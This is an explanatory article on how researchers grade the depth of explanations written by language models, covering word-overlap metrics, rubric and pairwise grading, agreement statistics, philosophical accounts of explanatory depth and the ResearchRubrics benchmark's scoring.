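# Grading the Depth of Explanations Written by Language Models

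## Why explanations are harder to grade than short answers

Language models answer many "why" and "how" questions, often in several paragraphs. Researchers grade these answers to compare models and to supply scores that developers use in training. In this field, an explanation is an answer of a paragraph or more that tells the reader why or how something is so. Definitions of depth differ, but it is roughly how far an explanation gets to the causes, principles and connections behind the facts. The grader may be a person or a second language model, called a "model grader" or, in many papers, an "LLM-as-a-judge".

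The question "How much should someone who has had a kidney stone drink each day?" has a checkable answer. *Seminal papers in urology* (Collingridge and O'Callaghan, 2024) gives it as at least 2.5 litres, citing both the American and the European guidelines. A program can mark a response by looking for that number.

"Why does drinking more water help?" is harder to grade because good answers can differ widely. One good answer gives the mechanism, which is that more water makes more urine, and this dilutes the salts that form stones. A deeper version, similar to the explanation in *Balancing Stone Prevention and Kidney Function*, adds that dilution keeps the urine from becoming supersaturated, and that crystals need supersaturated urine to start and to grow. Another good answer cites evidence. In the five-year Italian trial that Collingridge and O'Callaghan review, stones came back in 12 of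 the 99 people who drank more and in 27 of the 100 who did not. These answers are all correct but have almost no sentences in common. A bad answer could state the 2.5 litres and the trial figures correctly but never mention dilution, and a grader who checked its facts one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found that earlier papers had defined long-form questions inconsistently. They defined a long-form question as one that expresses a single, well-defined need for information and takes several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description to answer. They argued that length alone could not be the test, because one question can have correct answers of very different lengths.

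### From word overlap to model graders

Early work used far weaker models than today's, but its failures explain most of current practice. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large dataset of questions that need explanations. It contains 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people answer one another in simple language. About 45% are "why" questions, and the answers average 131 words, compared with 2 in TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions.

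Older datasets mostly had answers of a word or a phrase, so a program could score a model by matching strings. Fan and colleagues used the reply with the most votes as the reference answer, but for 63% of the questions, readers had also voted up at least one other reply. The team also read a sample of 500 replies and judged 94.5% correct, but only 90.2% both correct and explanatory.

Researchers have compared models' answers with reference answers using ROUGE, a family of measures from research on summaries. ROUGE-N counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) warns that a text can carry the same content as the reference without sharing any of its wording. For example, if the reference is "Drinking more water dilutes the urine,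 so salts stay dissolved," replacing "dilutes" with "concentrates" makes the sentence false, but nine of its ten words still match in order. The sentence "Extra fluid lowers the concentration of minerals below the point where crystals form" is true, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the".

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, then showed how poorly the leaderboard's measure, ROUGE-L, graded answers. Five copies of the question, with no answer, scored 20.0, while RAG, a well-known system that looked up documents before answering, scored 16.1. Their own system scored 24.4 and the longest human answer 21.2, yet volunteers who saw the two side by side preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%, with the rest ties.

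The volunteers who graded answers for Krishna and colleagues were mostly computer science graduate students, but the questions ranged over history, politics and biology. They said that they often could not judge whether an answer was correct, and that paragraph-long answers were tiring to compare.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of answers, then checked whether automatic measures could predict their choices. None did so reliably. ROUGE matched the experts' choices 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 68% for always picking the longer answer. Two experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from valuing different things. Xu and colleagues concluded that a single overall score was not meaningful,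 and that qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy should be scored separately.

Language models then took over much of the grading. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first asked a strong model for a single rating and found the ratings noisy. They moved to explicit lists of criteria, and more recently to lists on which every item is pass or fail. They still use pairwise comparison, now largely to check the model graders. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve benchmarks for long research reports. All twelve use a language model as the grader, and the developers of six validated its grading against people's choices between reports.

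### Four ways of grading

A person or a model can do any of these, but they are not the same job.

A **holistic score** is one number for the whole answer, often from 1 to 5. The grader sees the question and the answer and has to decide what a 3 looks like, whether to deduct a point for leaving out supersaturation, and how to keep the standard consistent from day to day. Averaging several graders' scores helps. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for systems that write professional research reports, three experts each rated every report's depth from 1 to 10, and the mean of their ratings became the human standard.

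In **pairwise comparison**, graders only choose the better of two answers, though some versions allow a tie. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the case for this method to Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one on its own. Hwang and colleagues note that graders also don't have to learn and apply exact definitions of each criterion. However, one explanation still wins when both are poor, and the choice alone doesn't record why.

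In **comparison with a reference answer**, the grader judges how closely a new answer matches the meaning of one that experts have checked. ELI5 also compares answers with a reference, but it counts shared words instead of using a reader's judgement. A reference helps a grader who does not know the subject, but the grade can be wrong if the reference is out of date. *Prevention of urinary stones with hydration* (Desai, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,658 people with a history of stones received either ordinary care or a programme of coaching, reminders and payments to drink more. The programme raised urine volume, but stones returned in 19% of that group and 20% of the other. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, in *Largest Study of Its Kind Tests Hydration Strategy for Kidney Stones*, still treats high fluid intake as important and attributes the result to the difficulty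 of keeping it up. The trial therefore leaves the dilution mechanism intact but contradicts a 2024 reference answer that says encouraging people to drink more will halve recurrences. A grader using that reference would mark down an answer that correctly reflected the trial.

A **rubric** breaks the judgment into criteria, such as "explains that extra urine dilutes stone-forming salts". The grader decides whether the answer meets each one, and the points, often weighted, add up to a score. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, describe this weighted sum as the typical form and argue that it handles alternatives and dependencies between criteria badly. Each decision is small and leaves a record, but the rubric's writer has to anticipate what a good answer will contain, and an excellent explanation gets no credit for good reasoning that the criteria don't cover.

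Yang and colleagues directly tested how much the choice between rubrics and pairwise comparison matters. They prompted one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to answer each of 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, so the intended order was known. Practising lawyers then graded the answers using both methods. The order from pairwise comparison correlated with the intended order at 0.908 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The order from rubrics correlated at only 0.150, and grading with rubrics took more than twice as long. These results hold for these particular rubrics and for quality differences that came from prompts, so they do not show that rubrics fail in general.

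### Reading an agreement figure

Nearly all evidence about graders takes the form of an agreement figure. Suppose two graders label 100 explanations as deep or shallow.

| | Grader B: deep | Grader B: shallow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: deep | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Grader A: shallow | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose two graders label the same 100 answers as deep or shallow. They agree that 60 are deep and 20 are shallow, so their raw agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Each grader calls 70% of the answers deep. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "deep" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and on "shallow" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), or 58% in total. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieve, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1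 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Macro-F1, a common measure for comparing a model grader with human labels, is the plain average of a separate score for each verdict. Each score is twice the number of shared verdicts divided by the total number of times the two graders gave that verdict. This gives 120 / 140, or 0.86, for "deep" and 40 / 60, or 0.67, for "shallow", with an average of about 0.76. The rarer verdict counts as much as the common one, so a grader cannot do well by calling everything deep.

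The same table gives a raw agreement of 80%, a kappa of 0.52 and a macro-F1 of 0.76, all of them correct. One figure can't substitute for another, because the relation between them changes with the mix of answers. If two graders agree that 80 of 100 answers are deep, and each calls a different 10 of the remaining 20 shallow, raw agreement is still 80%, but kappa falls to −0.11 and macro-F1 to 0.44. Real data can be more lopsided than that. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three expert raters agreed on 99.0% of their labels for one property, but kappa was only 0.17 because one label covered 99.3% of the cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, citing a 1990 paper by Cicchetti and Feinstein on the paradox, and reports alternatives such as Gwet's AC1 that hold up better when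 one label dominates. That is reasonable, but a low kappa on such data is still a warning, because graders who almost never saw a shallow answer have given little evidence that they could recognise one.

Agreement between graders also depends on how many grades they can choose from. *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark on newly coined Korean words, compares one model grader with one human on the same 150 judgments. On a three-level scale, they agreed 81.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. Merging the levels into "exact" and "not exact" raised agreement on the same judgments to 89.3% and kappa to 0.77. On longer scales, measured agreement depends heavily on whether near misses count. The three model graders in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gave identical ratings on a five-point scale 59% of the time and came within one point of each other 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic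 related to kappa that can give partial credit for near misses, was 0.82.

Correlations show whether two graders put answers in a similar order, so a grader who is two points too harsh on every answer can still correlate almost perfectly with a fair one. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports both correlations and the average size of the model grader's errors.

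Papers still list agreement figures together when they use different statistics. In the table that Hwang and colleagues compiled, one benchmark's model grader matches people at a kappa of 0.72 and another's at 75%. The second figure is raw agreement, which equals a kappa of 0.5 when the labels are evenly split between two categories, so the two results may be further apart than they look. It is safer to compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, using the same items and the same statistic. *BLUEX v2* (2026) does this for open-ended Brazilian exam questions. Two human reviewers reached a kappa of 0.82 with each other, and the model grader reached 0.69 with one of them and 0.64 with the other.

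### Reliability and validity

Agreement between graders measures reliability, which is whether a second grader, or the same grader a week later, would reach the same verdict. Validity is whether the verdict reflects the quality it is supposed to reflect, and it is usually called construct validity when that quality is abstract, like depth. Two graders who both reward long answers will agree closely, but their grades will measure length rather than depth.

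Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a reliable but invalid grader to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They had seven model graders judge whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. The graders correctly kept their verdicts 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the style of a claim, but they changed their verdicts only 31.9% of the time when a small edit changed the correct verdict. These graders would have passed a test that measured only consistency. The exact figures do not carry over to grading depth, because overclaiming is a different property.

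Getting graders to agree with one another does not necessarily make them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, took five model graders (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and had one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the rubric clauses on which the group disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, the graders' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero.

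Experts are the usual standard in such studies, but Yang and colleagues point out that human raters can also converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality. This meant that neither rubrics nor pairwise choices could serve as a neutral check on the other, so the researchers wrote the quality differences into the legal answers beforehand.

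## What makes an explanation deep

To check whether a grade reflects depth, we first need to define depth. Philosophers of science have tried to define it for scientific explanations, and education researchers have done something similar for students' answers. They agree that a list of true facts is shallow, but disagree about what would improve it. Anyone who writes a rubric for depth therefore adopts one of these competing views, often without noticing.

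Two invented answers to one question show where the definitions differ. The question is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The first answer is a list:

> Water boils at about 95 °C in Denver and about 70 °C on the summit of Everest. Air pressure on the summit is about a third of that at sea level. Pasta takes longer to cook at altitude. Food cooks faster in a pressure cooker.

The second gives a mechanism:

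> Water boils when its vapour can push outwards as hard as the air pushes in. Heating the water strengthens the vapour's push. Mountain air pushes less, so the vapour can match it at a lower temperature.

All of these sentences are true. Suppose a rubric has four points: boiling temperature falls with height, air pressure falls too, food takes longer to cook, and pressure cookers speed cooking up. The list mentions all four, and the mechanism mentions only two. The list therefore scores higher on coverage, the share of the rubric's points that an answer mentions, whether or not it connects them. But someone who read only the list wouldn't know why the water boils sooner.

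### Questions about what would have happened

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, begin by contrasting Newton's explanation of the tides, which is deep, with "the car sped up because Mary pressed the pedal", which is a real explanation but a shallow one. They argue that the deeper of two explanations lets people answer more questions of the form "what would have happened if things had been different?"

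One of their examples is a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertiliser, and U stands for unknown influences. If a gardener gives more water and the height changes by roughly the amount the formula predicts, the formula explains the height to some degree. But it would fail if the gardener gave most of the season's water on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would presumably still hold under that change and many others, so it would explain the height more deeply. Hitchcock and Woodward call the range of changes over which a relationship continues to hold its "invariance". Each change must affect the outcome only through the variable being tested. Watering with a hose strong enough to damage the plant doesn't test the effect of water, because the damage also affects the height.

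On this view, perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to turn an unstated constant into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, but only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also give the time for a drop on Mars.

The list barely counts as an explanation by this standard. A reader could use its two temperatures to guess the boiling point of water at a hut halfway up Everest. The guess would be wrong if someone had pressurised the hut, and the list doesn't connect its fact about pressure to its facts about boiling. A reader given the mechanism could work out that case, and could also work out that a pan of water at sea level would boil at a lower temperature if someone pumped away the air above it.

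Some true statements don't meet even the list's standard. For example, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

Covering more topics doesn't make an explanation deeper. Suppose a physicist joins Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The combination covers more of the world than Galileo's law alone, but it doesn't explain any better why an object took three seconds to fall. A model can lengthen an answer in the same way, by adding true and interesting material about neighbouring topics.

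Hitchcock and Woodward also warn that depth has more than one dimension. A deep theory may predict less accurately, within a narrow range, than a simple formula fitted to the data, which is a good reason to score accuracy and depth separately. Drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, they also accept that filling in more of the chain of causes can improve an explanation. For example, one could add to the mechanism that mountain air is thinner because less air presses down on it from above. This takes the explanation one step further back but doesn't change the account of boiling.

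### Leaving out what makes no difference

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, a summary of a 2008 book with the same title, puts more weight on what an explanation leaves out. In this account, a good explanation contains only the causes that made a difference to whether the event happened. Strevens starts with a full causal story and removes or weakens every detail he can while the story still makes the event certain, or at least very likely. If a brick breaks a window, the explanation includes the brick but not the fine details that determined the pattern of the cracks, unless someone asked about the pattern.

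Strevens would cut the pasta, Denver and Everest from the list. The fact about air pressure concerns a real cause, but the list doesn't link it to boiling, so it doesn't lead to the conclusion. Little could be removed from the mechanism without breaking it. Strevens would therefore rank the two answers as Hitchcock and Woodward would, but for a different reason.

Hitchcock and Woodward can disagree with Strevens about whether adding detail to a mechanism makes an explanation deeper. Suppose an explanation of boiling adds the sentence "Water molecules attract one another, and the strength of that attraction affects how fast the vapour's push grows as the water warms." For Hitchcock and Woodward this is an improvement, since it helps answer questions about what would happen if the attraction were weaker. For Strevens it depends on what the person asked. If the question is why water boils at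 a lower temperature on a mountain at all, the sentence is padding, because liquids with weaker or stronger attraction show the same effect. If the question is why it boils at 70 °C on Everest and not at 85 °C, the strength of the attraction matters and the sentence should stay. A rubric's writer therefore has to fix the exact question before deciding whether such detail earns points.

Strevens acknowledges that people use "deep" in two senses, for explanations that go far down towards physics and for explanations that are strikingly general. Philosophers have argued for decades about which matters more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reviews the dispute. Elliott Sober held that low-level detail never makes an explanation worse. Carl Craver called a famous model of the nerve impulse a mere "mechanism sketch" because it described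 channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but not the molecules that open and close them.

The case of smoking and lung cancer suggests that a less detailed explanation can be deeper. Any one carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some of the cancers, while smoking accounts for most of them, and doctors who want to prevent the disease target smoking. Critics, including Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, have objected that Hitchcock and Woodward's test always favours the most detailed explanation, since more detail always answers more questions. Woodward has replied to this objection. Weslake's *Explanatory Depth* (2010) defends the view that explanations in other sciences can be deeper than explanations in fundamental physics. So a grader who gives extra points for technical detail takes a position that many specialists reject.

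Neither philosophical account provides a scale for measuring depth. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens asks for the best combination of generality, accuracy and cohesion (roughly, that the different physical ways of producing the effect resemble one another) but never says how to measure these or trade them against each other. Hitchcock and Woodward's test has a similar gap, because there is no natural way to count the "what if" questions an explanation answers. Both accounts are better for ranking two explanations of the same thing than for giving either one an absolute score.

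### Listing, relating and extending

In a very common way of marking essays, described by Collis in *Using The SOLO Taxonomy*, the teacher awards something for each relevant point, then adjusts the total for "quality" by some private calculation. Kevin Collis and John Biggs developed the SOLO ("structure of the observed learning outcome") taxonomy as an alternative. *Evaluating the Quality of Learning* (Biggs and Collis, 1981) sets it out at book length. Education Week (2014) quotes Biggs as explaining that it assesses quality rather than "how many bits of this and of that" students got right.

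Hattie and Brown's technical report for asTTle (2004), a New Zealand project that built school tests, defines the four main levels:

- **Unistructural:** the answer uses one relevant idea.
- **Multistructural:** it uses several ideas but doesn't connect them.
- **Relational:** it integrates the ideas into a coherent whole.
- **Extended abstract:** it generalises that whole beyond the material given.

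The first two levels count as surface learning and the other two as deep. An explanation can go from one idea to several by adding more, but connecting them into a whole is a qualitative change that extra facts alone can't produce.

The list about boiling water is multistructural and the mechanism is relational, so the mechanism ranks higher on all three accounts. To reach the top level, the mechanism needs a sentence such as "For the same reason, a dairy can boil water out of milk at a low temperature by pumping air out of the tank."

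Hitchcock and Woodward would call that sentence extra breadth. They imagine two nerve circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail, and argue that the explanation of the common circuit need not be deeper just because the circuit occurs in more species. Strevens values generality, but he gets it by removing details that don't matter, and adding a second example doesn't remove any.

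The disagreement comes partly from the accounts' different purposes. Biggs and Collis wanted to know what a student had understood, and a student who can apply an idea to dairies has probably understood it. People who grade a model's answer usually want to know what the reader gets from it. The dairy sentence might help a reader apply the idea elsewhere, but that is an assumption that experiments can test.

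A false explanation can also score well on SOLO, a weakness that matters more for language models than for schoolchildren. A third answer might read: "Mountain air contains less oxygen, so less oxygen dissolves in the water. Without it the water molecules hold together less tightly, so they escape at a lower temperature." This is false, but it integrates several ideas into a coherent whole, and under the definitions in the asTTle report a grader could easily call it relational. Hitchcock and Woodward require the relationship to hold when somebody changes the cause, and Strevens requires a correct causal story, so for them it explains nothing. Models write fluent sentences with "because" and "so" whether or not the connection is real, so anyone who grades their answers with SOLO needs a separate check that each link is true.

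The asTTle project applied the levels to test questions as well as to answers. Panels of teachers agreed on each question's level by a two-thirds majority. Some benchmarks for language models also classify their questions, for instance by "logical nesting depth", but a model can give a shallow answer to a deep question.

### Depth for different readers

The accounts so far mostly leave out the reader. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the intended reader into account when grading. They asked ten models to explain 2,194 concepts related to mental, physical and social well-being, once for the general public and once for experts, which gave 43,880 explanations. Two model graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria and compared it with one from a baseline model, Qwen-3-14B.

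Accuracy was a criterion for both audiences, but the other four differed:

| General public | Experts |
|---|---|
| Accessibility: simple, everyday language | Terminology: the field's own vocabulary |
| Conciseness: no needless words | Depth: "comprehensive and nuanced analysis" |
| Demonstration: analogies, stories or examples | Critique: limitations and controversies |
| Utility: practical advice | Substantiation: references to published research |

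So an extra paragraph of nuance could gain points for depth with one audience and lose points for conciseness with the other. A score for "explanation quality" would be hard to interpret without a stated audience.

Jiang and colleagues chose the criteria for each audience in advance, drawing on earlier work about what laypeople and specialists need, so their study doesn't show that ordinary readers have no use for depth. Their definition of depth also differs from the ones above. "Comprehensive" is close to coverage, and an answer could be comprehensive and nuanced without giving a cause. Accessibility and depth conflict mainly when depth means more material. The mechanism for boiling water, for example, is short, has no jargon and would suit the general public, but it is deeper than the list on all three earlier accounts.

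The models scored lower for accuracy when writing for experts than when writing for the public. DeepSeek-V3's average fell from 4.72 to 3.41, and o4-mini's fell from 4.73 to 3.72. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to invent or misstate details when they write for specialists. That may well be true of those 2025 models, but the graders judged accuracy against definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary. A specialist's definition can be correct and still differ from Wikipedia's, so some of the drop may come from the choice of reference definitions.

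The graders were less dependable on the expert versions too. Jiang and colleagues compared the graders' judgments with people's on 50 explanations per model. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was generally higher for explanations written for the public than for the expert versions. It was also higher for very good and very bad explanations than for those in between.

### One rubric for every explanation

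Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik’s Cube*, tried the opposite approach. They wanted a single rubric, which they named Rubrik, that would work for explanations of any kind, and they drew its criteria from psychology, education and research on language generation. The rubric has three levels, each of which includes the one below:

- A **commentary** states an action, such as choosing an answer, and gives a reason for it.
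- A **justification** adds evidence.
- An **argument** adds emotional appeals and qualifiers, which signal that the writer wants to persuade.

Each level also has quality tests, eight in total. A commentary must have good grammar, suitable words, cohesion, coherence, conciseness and a style appropriate to the context. The evidence in a justification must be plausible, and an argument must make the writer's stance clear. The grader starts at the lowest level, makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, and stops at the first failure. A grader who decides that an explanation isn't concise labels it a "bad commentary", even if it also gives excellent evidence.

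To test the rubric, the team assembled CUBE, a dataset of 26,420 explanations. Six models wrote 24,000 of them and seven people wrote the other 2,420. Each explanation justifies an answer to a multiple-choice question about common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension or the level of a learner's essay. According to the counts in *Rubrik's Cube*, two human experts and GPT-4o graded 920 explanations, GPT-4o alone graded another 4,140, and the remaining 21,360 have no grades. The summary that accompanies the paper, however, describes the whole dataset as graded for quality.

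On those 920, the graders mostly saw justifications, whether a person or a model had written them, and they called few explanations bad. The bad explanations from models were nearly always wordy (about 97% of those from open models and 99% from closed ones), while those from people were more often incoherent. Among the human writers, the language-assessment specialists mainly had trouble with grammar, and the general contractors with coherence.

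Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed a measure of agreement for nested categories. On this measure, the two human graders scored 0.86 for the level and 0.88 for the finer decisions. With GPT-4o included in the comparison, the figures were 0.84 and 0.86. However, model graders tended to favour "justification", which could inflate agreement when most of the explanations were justifications. A second measure, designed to correct for that, gave only 0.48. Human graders also made most of the decisions that an explanation qualified for no level. Because both measures are new, none of these figures can be compared with a kappa from another study.

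Rubrik's levels are also a poor guide to depth. An explanation reaches higher levels by adding evidence and then persuasion, neither of which has much to do with causes. The explanation of boiling water gives a mechanism but no data, so it would probably remain a commentary. Adding the boiling temperature on Everest might make it a justification, but readers would understand no more about why water boils sooner there. This is reasonable in a rubric for defending decisions, where readers need evidence, and Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say that the rubric doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning. But a benchmark that reported its levels as "depth" would be mislabeling them.

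### When a score measures depth

Mislabelled scores are a general problem. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in the qualities that benchmarks set out to measure, in the tasks and in the scoring, and concluded that these undermined claims based on the results. Their recommendations include defining the quality first and then measuring only that.

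The accounts above disagree about whether detail below the level of the question should earn points, whether applications to other cases should, and which reader the answer is for. A benchmark's definition of depth has to settle these questions. Developers can reasonably answer them differently, but then their "depth" scores may not be comparable.

Developers then need to check that the scores follow the definition, even when graders agree closely. With the boiling-water answers, they could pad the list with more true facts until it is three times as long as the mechanism. If the list then scores higher for depth than the mechanism, the test is measuring coverage or length. Replacing the real mechanism with the story about oxygen should lower the score sharply. If it doesn't, the graders are responding to how connected an answer sounds. Replacing technical terms with everyday ones, while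 keeping every causal link, should barely change the score unless the definition counts terminology.

Hitchcock and Woodward's account also implies that readers who understand the deeper of two explanations should be better at predicting what happens in a case it never mentions, such as a pan in a pressurised hut. Testing this requires real readers, and if a depth score couldn't predict their results, there would be little reason to think it measures depth.

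## Scoring explanations against expert-written rubrics

Grading explanations for depth requires turning a definition of depth into criteria and deciding how much weight to give each one. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 101 prompts in *ResearchRubrics*. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations.

ResearchRubrics is a benchmark for "deep research" systems, which search the web in many steps and then write a report of up to several thousand words. Some prompts ask about causes or principles, such as what caused a historical conflict, while others ask for a travel plan or a piece of fiction. The benchmark therefore tests more than explanation, but the paper documents each step of writing a rubric for a single question and having a model apply it.

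### Writing the criteria

Three people worked on each prompt. The first drafted the prompt and its criteria, sometimes starting from a question on a forum. The second reviewed the draft, and the two revised it until the second approved it. The third reviewed the result independently and made any last changes. Language models wrote none of the criteria, because people who only check a model's draft may stay too close to it. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per prompt.

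Sharma and colleagues illustrate rubric revision with a question about whether social media has done more good or harm. One criterion in the first draft is "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?", with a weight of 1. The second draft changes this to "a few key areas" and raises the weight to 5. The final version requires at least five areas of society and gives examples, such as mental health and the economy. Two graders are much more likely to agree on whether an answer meets the final version, since they only have to count the areas. But the criterion still measures coverage, so an answer could meet it by naming five areas without explaining any of them.

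The "experts" had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and experience designing tasks. They worked only on subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists. That is probably fine for a comparison of phones but riskier for a historical question, where a non-specialist may not know which causes historians now take seriously.

The finished rubrics have between 20 and 43 criteria each, and 2,593 in total. Sharma and colleagues divide them into six kinds:

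| Kind of criterion | Share of all criteria | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 39.4% | Points that an informed reader would expect without asking |
| Explicit requirements | 27.7% | Points that the prompt asks for |
| Synthesis | 15.8% | Connections between sources or parts of the question |
| Communication | 7.8% | Clarity, organisation and tone |
| Instructions | 5.8% | Format, exclusions and other constraints |
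| References | 3.5% | Citations that support the claims |

The synthesis criteria come closest to measuring depth. Their definition contrasts connecting information with "merely listing facts", which is roughly the difference between a relational and a multistructural answer in the SOLO taxonomy. The largest group, implicit requirements, mostly measures coverage. In the paper's example, a good explanation of a medical treatment also mentions side effects or costs. A sentence about costs would earn those points without explaining any more about how the treatment works.

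Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, positive for good features and negative for faults. For example, sweeping claims about mental health without citations have a weight of −4 in the social media rubric. Criteria with weights of ±4 or ±5 are "mandatory", meaning that an answer that gets them wrong is fundamentally flawed. The rest are optional.

### Deep questions and deep answers

Sharma and colleagues also label every prompt on three scales of difficulty. "Conceptual breadth" is the number of topics or fields involved. "Exploration" is how much the prompt leaves open. "I want to change careers" rates high because the system has to work out what the person cares about. "Logical nesting" is the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another. A prompt is "shallow" if it takes one step, "intermediate" if it takes two or three, and "deep" if it takes four or more. One deep prompt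 is a request for an investment strategy, a test of it against two historical scenarios, and contingency plans.

By this definition 36 of the 101 prompts are deep, but the benchmark doesn't necessarily test whether the answers are deep. The score depends on the criteria, and fewer than one in six of those concern synthesis. A rubric for the investment prompt could consist mainly of items such as "names two historical scenarios" and "gives current inflation". A system could then score well by including this information, even if its strategy didn't follow from it.

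A question that scores low on the nesting scale can also have a deep answer. "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" would score low because answering it takes perhaps one or two steps. One answer might list facts about altitude while another explains vapour pressure, and a grader with a rubric could easily tell them apart.

### From verdicts to a score

The model grader gets the answer and one criterion, along with the criterion's category and weight. It decides whether the answer satisfies the criterion fully, partly or not at all, and has to give its reasons and quote evidence. The score for the answer is then

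score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and m is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion with a negative weight, "satisfied" means that the answer has the fault it describes.

An invented rubric for the boiling question gives 2 points for each of three facts and 5 for the mechanism, for a total of 11. The short answer gives the mechanism and one fact. The long answer gives all three facts, but its only explanation of the mechanism is that "low pressure makes boiling easier", so the grader marks the mechanism as partly explained.

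| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling temperature falls with height | 2 | Met | Met |
| Food takes longer to cook | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Pressure cookers speed up cooking | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Water boils when its vapour can push as hard as the air | 5 | Met | Partly met |
| **Score with partial credit** | | **7/11 (64%)** | **8.5/11 (77%)** |
| **Score without partial credit** | | **7/11 (64%)** | **6/11 (55%)** |

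The long answer beats the short one only if the rubric gives partial credit. Raising the mechanism's weight wouldn't be enough to change that result, because the short answer would win only if the mechanism weighed more than 8, and the scale stops at 5. The rubric's writer would have to reduce the facts to 1 point each or split the mechanism into several criteria. A writer can therefore label the mechanism "mandatory" in a rubric that still scores a list of facts above an explanation of the mechanism.

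In a rubric with 26 criteria, one mandatory item counts for even less. If the positive weights added up to 75, omitting the mechanism entirely would lower the score by less than 7 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish. Some other benchmarks sort criteria into tiers or set thresholds for the essential ones.

Negative weights can penalize a false mechanism. Suppose the rubric also gives a weight of −4 to blaming the lack of oxygen. An answer that includes all three facts but also blames the lack of oxygen would then score 2/11, or 18%. Negative weights only penalize errors that the rubric's writer anticipates. Scores can also fall below zero, because the formula has no minimum score, according to the documentation for the testing toolkit EvalScope.

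Dropping partial credit makes scoring more lenient on negative criteria, because an answer that partly commits a fault loses no points. Sharma and colleagues describe it as the stricter method because a partly met positive criterion earns nothing. In their social media example, an answer gains 5 points for naming enough areas and partly commits a fault weighted −4. It scores 3 points with partial credit and 5 without.

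### What the scores showed

Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial systems in 2025. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without partial credit the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%, but the order stayed the same.

In other benchmarks, the ranking of systems can depend on how the developers combine the grades. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compared three systems on 70 consulting tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall because it had the fewest outright failures, but Gemini won more of the direct comparisons and more often passed every check on a task. A buyer who most needs to avoid outright failures would therefore choose a different system from one who wants the best possible report.

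Newer ResearchRubrics scores aren't always directly comparable with these. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses the method without partial credit and excludes reports that are missing or lack complete grades. Search tools and other software around a model also affect its score. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the newer model Kimi K3 scored only 58.0% with the researchers' own tools.

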